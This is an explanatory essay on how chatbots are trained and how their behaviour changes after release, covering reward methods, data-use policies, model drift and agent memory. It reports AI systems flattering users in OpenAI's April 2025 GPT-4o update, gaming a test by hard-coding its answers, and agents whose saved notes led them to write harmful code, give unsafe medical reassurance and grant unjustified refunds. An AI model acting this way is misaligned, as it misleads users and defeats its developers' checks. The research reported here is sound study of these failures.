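In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a score for it. For the question "What is 17 × 24?", the label would be 408. If the model answers 398, a reward of 0 shows that the answer is wrong but not that it is 10 too low. Training on a label can raise the probability of the right answer even if the model would never have produced it, whereas training on a reward can only make the model's own outputs more or less likely.

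A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a report on a model that does research with search tools, describes how the model produces a group of answers to the same question, each answer receives a reward, and the rewards are normalised within the group. Suppose one of four answers is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer a value of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The gradient step then raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the others, in proportion to these values. The step would become ordinary supervised learning if a person's answer replaced the model's and the value were fixed at 1.

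In its simplest form, the method gives every word of an answer the same value. A correct result therefore makes all the steps that led to it more likely, including two mistakes that happened to cancel out. If all four answers are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model answers a question correctly once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight answers includes a correct one about 8% of the time. For much harder questions, a group almost never includes one.

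For this reason *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on training with rewards, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts more emphasis on what the method can create, describing how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, developed useful reasoning behaviours through rewards without its developers programming them in. The two accounts are compatible because training can make a rare behaviour common, and later rounds start from the new behaviour. After many rounds, the model may do things that the original would practically never have done.

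Rewards can come from live users after release, but in the stages that follow, developers apply them before release.

### Pretraining and demonstrations

Pretraining is next-word prediction on a very large scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two DeepSeek-V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Some developers divide pretraining into stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a main pretraining stage, a "midtraining" stage and a stage for longer texts.

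The people who wrote the training texts supplied the targets, and engineers decide which texts to include. The resulting base model has broad knowledge of language and facts and can continue many kinds of writing, but the targets contain no information about which kind a user wants. After "What is 17 × 24?", it may write "What is 18 × 25?", as if continuing a page of exercises.

GPT-2 got 52.66% right on a test that asks for the last word of a passage. Most of its errors were words that could have come next but could not have ended the sentence. When Radford and colleagues filtered out very common words, a rough way to exclude such answers, accuracy rose to 63.24%. Part of the shortfall therefore came from the model not using the fact that the sentence had to end there.

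Supervised fine-tuning addresses this with demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers. The loss is still the negative logarithm of the next word's probability. In *Marco DeepResearch*, the developers apply a mask so that only the words of the assistant's answer count:

loss = −[m₁ × ln p(word 1) + m₂ × ln p(word 2) + …]

Here m is 1 for the assistant's words and 0 for the instructions and for anything a tool returned. The model is trained to produce the answer to the question about 17 × 24, but not the question itself or the web pages it looked up. As in the translation example, supervised learning is next-word prediction on part of a text.

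People write some of the demonstrations, but other models are increasingly used to produce them too. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning data that combine human-written prompts with instructions generated by stronger models. A label at this stage may therefore be another model's output and contain that model's errors.

Demonstrations teach the model to respond as an assistant, with a suitable format and length. They do not show which features of an answer matter, or how much worse another answer would have been. If a demonstration gives an exact date that was not in the pretraining data, the loss falls when the model produces such dates, whether or not it has any basis for them. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that none of the demonstrations cover.

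### Learning from preferences

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect such choices and use them to train a reward model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the reward model as a separate model that learns from people's rankings and gives any text a single score.

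A standard formula connects scores to choices. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that a person prefers A. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the probability is 73%, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. When A's score is 1 higher, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, the training step brings the two scores closer together. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher.

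The reward model learns by supervised learning, with each person's choice as the label. Reinforcement learning begins when the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an alternative that needs less computation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Learning from preferences can therefore be entirely supervised or combine supervised and reinforcement learning.

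The people who compare answers set the training target, usually following the developer's instructions. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. It describes the aim of the later training as an assistant that behaves according to the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. This stage mainly affects tone, tact, the amount of detail and which requests the model refuses.

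Only differences between scores matter in the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. If both answers to the multiplication question are 398 and one has a friendlier explanation, the friendlier one wins, and the comparison doesn't show that both are wrong. A single score also hides disagreement. If half the people strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, both kinds get equal scores, as they would if nobody cared about length. And because the reward model only estimates preferences, the language model may learn to write answers that the reward model overrates.

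### Learning from automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check the model's result by comparing a final number with the correct answer, such as 408, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with such a check and typically gives a positive reward for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses this method because a program could clearly check the response to every prompt in the training data, and because errors in a reward model could have dominated the gradient. For Trinity Large, Arcee preferred automatic checks where they existed and used a reward model for the other prompts.

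The person who writes the check for a model's output decides what the model is trained to achieve, but sometimes another model does the checking. In *Marco DeepResearch*, a fast language model judges every result, and a second model re-examines the uncertain cases. A reward based on a model's judgment is less certain than one based on comparing two numbers, although both score only the outcome.

This stage teaches a model to keep working until it reaches a correct result. *What Broke & Why* lists decisions that are hard for a model to learn from examples alone, such as when to search again and when to stop. The check doesn't constrain how the model reaches the result. For example, if the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a model can earn the full reward by writing a program that stores those three lists in sorted order and can't sort any others.

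### Which stages a model goes through

Developers combine these stages in different ways. DeepSeek-V4's developers first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. They then combined the specialists' skills in one model through on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes text and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next word. If a specialist gives "ball" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" 0.25, the new model learns that both are reasonable, which it could not learn from a single author's sentence.

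*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation the standard sequence. Its developers left the algorithms unchanged and attributed essentially all the improvement to better training tasks and environments. This is their own account of one model, but it suggests the choice of tasks and environments now matters more than refinements to the algorithms.

*Represented but misread* (2026) compares language models before and after these stages, whose order varies between models. The developers of OLMo 2 7B used demonstrations, then direct preference optimization, then automatic checks. Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before direct preference optimization, then a further alignment stage. One version of OLMo 3 7B went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations.

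According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between such training and tests until the model meets their specifications. The test results therefore also influence the final weights, even though no gradient step uses them. Good scores may then be partly luck, as with the 20 models tried on the same 1,000 cases.

The final OLMo 2 7B checkpoint is one fixed set of weights, shaped by self-supervised, supervised and reinforcement learning. Whether the learning was supervised depends on the stage of training, so no single label fits the finished model. Test results also describe a model at a particular stage of training. Anthropic takes snapshots of its models during training and also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Unless otherwise specified, the results in its card for Claude Opus 5 come from the final snapshot, with safeguards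 included.

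## What happens to a chatbot after release

After release, a chatbot's weights normally stay the same until a new version replaces it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A chatbot therefore doesn't learn from a conversation as it happens, although the developer may use the transcript to train a later version.

Two public explanations of whether ChatGPT learns from its users can seem contradictory, but both are correct. OpenAI tells users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out, referring to the product over a series of versions. The University of Sydney (2025) told its readers that ChatGPT does not learn from their prompts on an ongoing basis, referring to the version they are using today.

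### The path of one correction

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the town library closes. It answers six o'clock, and the user replies that the library has closed at five since March. The chatbot apologises and gives five o'clock for the rest of the conversation.

The correction has not changed the model's weights, although this looks like learning. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes them as stateless functions, which keep nothing from one call to the next. For every reply, the model receives the whole conversation so far plus the new message. It now gives the right closing time because the correction is part of its input. Willison thinks it is natural to mistake this for learning, since chatbots imitate a human conversation partner and people constantly update their knowledge from what others tell them.

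If the user starts a new conversation, the input no longer contains the correction, and the chatbot may well answer "six" again. Some chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later inputs, which can fix the answer, but only for that user.

Praising or correcting a chatbot doesn't change its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer article on continual learning research, gives the example of a user telling a model that it did a good job. The article says it is a good thing that this has no effect, because hostile users could easily teach a model to produce racist answers if every piece of feedback changed it. Clicking a thumbs-down button doesn't change the weights immediately either, but it gives the company a record that it may use later.

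Meanwhile, the conversation is stored in the company's logs. Before it can affect a future version, the company's terms and the user's settings must permit training on it, and engineers must choose to include it. They could train the next version to predict the text of the conversation, write a demonstration in which an assistant gives the right closing time, or treat the user's objection as a sign that the first answer deserved a low reward. Users are sometimes wrong, so a company that cannot check a correction has a good reason to leave it out.

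A single correction also has little influence once it is in the training data. Developers usually average the gradients of many examples before each step. In the one-weight model, the first example had a gradient of −8, and a step on it alone moved the weight from 0.5 to 0.9. If that example shares a batch with 999 other examples whose gradients are zero, the average gradient is −0.008, and the step moves the weight only to 0.5004. The effect grows if many users make the same correction.

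Months later, the new version may say that the library closes at five, though the library may have changed its hours again by then. The user can't tell whether the correction contributed to the new answer, because the developer may also have trained on a newer copy of the library's website.

### When companies may train on conversations

The rules for training on conversations depend mainly on whether an account is personal or belongs to a business. OpenAI's rules, as updated in March 2026, allow it to train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Opting out covers new conversations but does not remove the effect of older ones from models already trained on them.

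OpenAI does not train on temporary chats while they remain temporary, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves a temporary chat, the account's usual settings apply to it. When a user deletes an ordinary chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Authorised staff and contractors may read conversations for certain purposes, including improving the models if the user has not opted out.

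For business customers the default is the opposite, and OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or from its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. This rule has applied to the API since 1 March 2023. Organisations can still choose to share feedback or their inputs and outputs. So OpenAI normally won't train on the user's correction if they type it into a chatbot that the library runs through the API, but it might if they type it into a personal ChatGPT account.

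In 2025, Anthropic changed its rules for training on conversations from personal accounts. Previously, it trained on them only if users had switched the setting on, but under the new policy it may do so unless they switch it off. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, and gave the starting date as 25 September. Anthropic's own log gives 28 September, which the company then moved to 8 October.

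Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same setting as a choice to allow training. That is accurate for a user who has made the choice, but Wheeler's wording is clearer about what happens to someone who leaves the setting on. Anthropic may also use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train models for its safety team, and data from people who explicitly opt in, for example by joining a testing programme. These rules cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions under those accounts. Commercial products have separate terms.

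Anthropic keeps new and resumed conversations for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. It does not use deleted conversations for future training. It also keeps feedback that users submit about an answer for five years, so that feedback can remain available through many versions of the model.

### What users believe

For *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a month. Participants saw a mock-up of a setting that stops a company from training on their chats and chose its most likely effect. The survey found that 54% correctly answered that future training would exclude their data but the model would keep patterns it had already learned. Another 36% thought the setting would remove those patterns too, and 10% thought it would do nothing. Almost half also expected that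 deleting their chats would remove what the model had learned from them, either at once or within a few days.

Only 61 of the 211 participants knew that they could opt out of training, and 15 had done so. When a company trains on conversations by default, most of the users who have not opted out may therefore not know that they can. They may not mind much, since about three quarters of participants were not at all or only slightly concerned about such training. The sample came from a recruitment website and more than 70% had a degree, so the figures may not hold for users in general.

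Some participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) doubted that the opt-out setting stopped the company from training on their data, and some feared that their confessions might appear in other people's chats. Of the controls in the study, the opt-out made people feel the least protected, partly because its presence made them worry that the company was training on their data.

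Users who fear that their confessions will appear in other people's chats have some reason to, but the risk comes from later versions of the model. The current version's weights are frozen, so a sentence from one user's chat cannot reach another user through them that same afternoon. A later version trained on the sentence could reproduce it, because language models memorise some of their training text. Malki and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers extracted names, addresses and social media profiles from GPT-2.

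Some people have a very different picture of how chatbots work. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Of the respondents, 45% thought a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Anyone who imagines a database might reasonably expect a correction to overwrite the wrong entry for everybody.

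### One name, several versions

A chatbot can change after release even if each checkpoint is frozen, because the operator can switch to a different checkpoint and keep the same name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that by May 2025 the company had released five major updates that changed the model's personality and helpfulness. Each update involved new training, but the model was still called GPT-4o.

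The operator can change a chatbot's instructions, filters, and routing, which determines which of several models answers a request. None of these changes requires a new name for the chatbot.

Software developers can partly protect themselves by requesting dated snapshots. The name "gpt-4-0613", for example, refers to the GPT-4 version of 13 June 2023, whereas "GPT-4" can refer to different versions at different times. A developer who requests the dated version gets the same checkpoint for as long as the provider offers it. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained that OpenAI maintained snapshots for only a few months. Developers then had to move to a newer one, and prompts they had carefully adjusted to the old version might stop working. Willison (2023) objected to the lack of release notes and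 asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Those complaints came during an argument about whether GPT-4 had deteriorated. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) had compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. They sent each snapshot the same questions, with the default instructions and a low temperature to limit random variation. The table gives some of the GPT-4 results from the revised paper of October 2023.

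| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey questions: answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems: code worked as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same code after removal of surrounding text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches: correct | 1.2% | 37.8% |
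| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Some scores rose and others fell, and GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4. On the prime numbers, GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. Answers can also change more than an average score shows. GPT-4's medical score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Random variation explains only a small part of such differences. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the opinion questions between versions, while two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June.

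In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the results showed only a change in GPT-4's behaviour, although many readers had taken them as proof that it had become less capable. A model may have a capability but not display it in response to a particular prompt. Capabilities come mostly from pretraining, and the cheaper fine-tuning that companies repeat regularly can bring them out or suppress them.

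The programming results fit this argument well. The June version wrapped its code in marks that format it for display, which made the code fail when Chen and colleagues submitted it unedited. In the first version of the paper, they did not check whether the code itself was correct. When they removed the extra text for the revision, the June version did better than the March one.

In the paper's first version, all 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the March and June versions on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could tell primes from composites and that only the usual guess had changed.

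Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's score still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This may not fully answer the criticism, because their composites were easier. They drew them at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of these end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called such numbers composite and every other number prime would get all 500 primes right and about 337 of the 500 composites, for a score of about 84%. The March version's score alone therefore doesn't prove that it could test for primes, though it may have done more than this program. Chen and colleagues read its reasoning for eight numbers, judged the logic mostly sound and found seven correct conclusions.

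Another task, added in the revision, gives better evidence of what happened. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Thirteen is happy, because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. When asked to think step by step, the March version got 83.6% right, against 27.0% without that instruction, so the written steps evidently helped. The June version got 35.2% with the instruction and 32.0% without. Its average answer had shrunk from over 2,000 characters to 10, because it gave just a number instead of working step by step as instructed.

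This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, although it doesn't show that another prompt would have recovered the June version's ability. The difference may not matter much to a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that a program built on GPT-4 can break just as badly when the model's behaviour changes as when its capability declines. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

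The numbers are now of historical interest, since they come from 2023 models. But the small drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's GardenBench score in July 2026 suggests that companies still change deployed models without announcing it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

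OpenAI had trained the update in the usual way, with demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. The rewards were based on several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of the changes was an additional reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

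An invented example shows how such an addition can tip the balance. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins:

honest: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

flattering: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

If approval counts for 40%, the honest answer totals 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now favours flattery. The honest answer's lead on the main reward is unchanged, but that reward now has less weight.

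In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It also saw the memory feature worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The account is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish results for versions leaving out one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the user feedback contributed.

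Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

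The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their clicks will also do well in a test that counts them. The held-out test in the earlier spam example had a similar defect when the people who had mislabelled the training messages also labelled the test messages.

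The best warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new version of the model before release. Nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, but several reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

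OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. By Sunday, it was clear from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which was possible because it still had the old checkpoint. The restoration took about 24 hours.

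The model was already sycophantic when OpenAI released it, and no click during those four days changed its weights. Users had influenced it through earlier clicks, which OpenAI had collected, turned into a reward and used to train a separate version. Their feedback had followed the same path as the correction about the library, but there was enough of it to make a difference.

Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good engineering report on a service failure. In the longer statement, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a new version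 first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. OpenAI conceded that its tests would still miss some problems and that real-world use would help to find them.

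## How behaviour changes while the weights stay fixed

If a chatbot's weights have not changed since its developer tested it, people may conclude that its behaviour has not changed either. They assume both that a frozen model gives each possible output the same probability whenever it receives the same input and that the inputs in use resemble those in the test. If both assumptions are true, the test results still apply.

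The premise about outputs is true of a model by itself, but of a deployed system only if the instructions, saved notes and other parts also stay the same. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents, systems that work through a task in several steps, often with tools. They note that random variation, plans that depend on earlier results and the availability of tools can lead an agent down different paths from the same starting point.

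Let x be the user's request and c everything else the model reads. Then

P(output | x) = sum over all c of P(c | x) × P(output | x, c)

Freezing the weights fixes the last factor, but P(c | x) can still change. Suppose a customer-service agent grants 1% of unjustified refund requests when its notes are empty and 40% when they contain a certain lesson. Testers who leave the notes empty will measure 1%. If the notes contain the lesson in half of deployed sessions and are empty in the rest, the actual rate is 20.5%. This is a shift in the inputs, like the law firm's longer messages, but the agent may have caused it by writing the lesson itself.

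The premise about inputs often fails because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible contexts. GPT-2's vocabulary alone allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. Other people also build things around a model that its developer did not foresee. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases. In one, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using more computation for each answer. Researchers have paid little attention to how long test results stay valid. Of the papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 105 mainly concern agents' behaviour and only 14 concern validity over time, although these counts don't measure the quality of the research.

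### Learning within a conversation

A model can do a task better because of examples or facts in its context, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a user pastes in five complaints labelled with a company's own categories and a sixth without a label, a language model can often categorise the sixth correctly, even if those categories never appeared in its training data.

The model uses these examples through attention, the part of the network that brings in information from other tokens. An attention layer scores each of those tokens for relevance to the current one, then adds up their information in proportion to the scores. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied linear attention, a simplified version that uses the scores directly instead of first turning them into positive shares that add up to 1. They proved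 that one such layer, with suitable weights, can make exactly the prediction a simple model would make after one gradient step on the examples in the context.

The one-weight model, which predicts wx, shows how this works. Let the context contain two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and ask for the output that belongs to 3. The starting weight is 0, and the loss is half the summed squared error:

loss = ½ × [(w × 1 − 2)² + (w × 2 − 4)²]

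gradient at w = 0: (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10

With a learning rate of 0.2, the step gives w = 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. The attention layer gets the same answer without ever computing w. It multiplies each example's target by a relevance score, which is the example's input times the new input, then adds up the results and scales the sum by 0.2:

prediction = 0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × 30 = 6

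The layer behaves as if it had a weight of 2, although none of its stored weights has changed. With the examples (1, −1) and (2, −2), the same layer predicts −3, as if the weight were −1.

The stored weights contain the learning rate of 0.2, so the layer cannot adapt it to the examples. Given the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), it predicts 12 for an input of 3, but the correct answer is 6. Von Oswald and colleagues found that training sets this rate to the value that works best on average over many tasks. Models with several layers can do better than plain gradient descent by learning to correct for the curvature of the loss.

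To test whether training finds the weights that the proof showed to exist, the researchers trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated problems, typically with ten examples each, and never repeated a problem. The trained layer did as well as one gradient step and made almost identical predictions, even on inputs from a different range than in training. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma later proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) that such a layer cannot do better than one gradient step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), by Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, concerns a variant of gradient descent in which the size of the step depends on its direction.

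These results come from small models that fit simple numerical relationships. Chatbots use the full form of attention, combine it with other kinds of layers and work with text. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". Other researchers have identified a different mechanism, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. These results therefore show that a frozen network can carry out a learning procedure, but not that a chatbot performs gradient descent when a user corrects it.

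### Documents, memories, notes and skills

A model loses what it learns from its context when the conversation ends, unless the system stores that information and puts it into a later context. Methods for doing this differ in who writes the stored material and who can remove it.

In retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the request and adds them to the context. People usually write the documents, and the operator decides which ones to include. If the operator of the library's chatbot adds a page with the new opening hours, every user can get the right closing time the same day. Deleting the page removes the information just as quickly.

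Memory features store information about one user. ChatGPT's memory feature began in April 2024 with saved memories, which the chatbot wrote during a conversation, usually when the user asked it to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can now also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, which it searches only when doing so is likely to improve the answer.

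ChatGPT stores a saved memory separately from the chat it came from, so a user who wants to remove the information has to delete both, along with any copies in files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may leave out details that still affect its answers.

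Agents can also keep notes on their own work. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes this feature in Anthropic's service for companies that build agents. The notes are ordinary files that agents write as they work and read in later sessions. Several agents can share one store of notes, and the developer decides which of them may write to it. A log records which agent and session each note came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or remove material from the history. Anthropic reports that the retailer Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97% with this feature, but the figure comes from the customer, not a controlled study.

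Some agents store procedures instead of facts. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot system that saves an action as a new skill when it succeeds at the edge of what an existing skill can do. The robot later retrieves the skill and adapts it to the objects in front of it, without a gradient step. The system merges some skills and lets others decay to stay within a fixed amount of memory. Software agents can similarly write a small program for one task and reuse it for the next.

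### What "dreaming" rewrites

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced features called dreaming. Judging by the companies' descriptions, both features rewrite notes and do not change the weights, although the name could suggest that the models retrain themselves overnight.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement of "dreaming" on 6 May. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Dreams*, describes it as a job that reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. The job then creates a second store, with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new observations added. It never changes the original store, so a developer can compare the two and delete the new one. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can also let the process update the memory without review.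 The same announcement reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal technology company.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes dreaming, a background process that combines a user's chats into a "memory state", which supplies context for later conversations. OpenAI introduced a first version in April 2025 and a more capable one on 4 June 2026, a date given by Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*. The process also revises entries as time passes. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that they went there in July 2026. Saved memories were not revised this way and often went out of date.

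Neither company mentions weights in these descriptions, so it is an inference that they stay fixed. The inference is very well supported for Anthropic, whose documentation lists a memory store as the only output. OpenAI gives fewer technical details but also describes the result as context that users can review. Remembered information can still influence the weights of later OpenAI models, because the company's rules for training on personal chats also cover it.

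### When an agent's notes make it less safe

Notes that help an agent with its work can also make it behave worse in other ways. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent a set of software problems and let it write down strategies from its attempts over three rounds. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model whose weights stayed the same. The researchers then sent it requests for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its context.

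Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With them, it refused only 54.4%, and 20.6% succeeded. In the remaining 25%, it presumably tried to comply but failed. Since the weights were identical, the added text must have caused the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether the advice in the notes was responsible or any long text about solving programming problems would have had a similar effect. A control group with equally long notes on another subject could have separated the two explanations.

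In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote records of past cases for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each of the 40 test cases combined one of these histories with a new request. In the medical example, earlier patients had given good ratings when the agent reassured them and suggested deep breathing. The new patient had been shot, and the agent again offered reassurance and breathing exercises. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions like this in more than 60% of cases, with GPT-5 doing so least often. Without the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe response.

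The researchers designed these histories to be misleading, so the 60% doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service is closer to ordinary use, because the agent built up its own history. The researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. With so few requests per test, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 43 percentage points, so small changes between tests are weak evidence of a real change. The agent's safety was stable at first but collapsed at round 60. In the logs, the researchers found that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. This is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but a single simulation can't show how common such sudden changes are.

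Telling the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of unsafe responses in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Neither rate returned to the level measured without memory.

Shao and colleagues found similar problems with tools and workflows. They gave agents 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool written for a harmless first task could be dangerous in the second. For example, a program that unpacks archives may be safe with ordinary archives but overwrite system files if given a tampered one. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks.

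In the workflow experiment, a search procedure looked for the sequence of steps that solved the most programming problems. The sequence it selected produced three answers and combined them. With this seemingly harmless change, the system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured more detailed answers, including more detailed harmful ones.

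### When context is enough

If notes and instructions can change behaviour this much, developers might not need to change the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Two methods changed only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a "playbook" of advice. Four methods trained the weights, and the other two compressed information into small added components or made temporary changes for each input.

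One experiment adapted the model to three unrelated subjects in turn: tool use, finance questions, and biology. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains the weights on new material while keeping the model close to its previous version, was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

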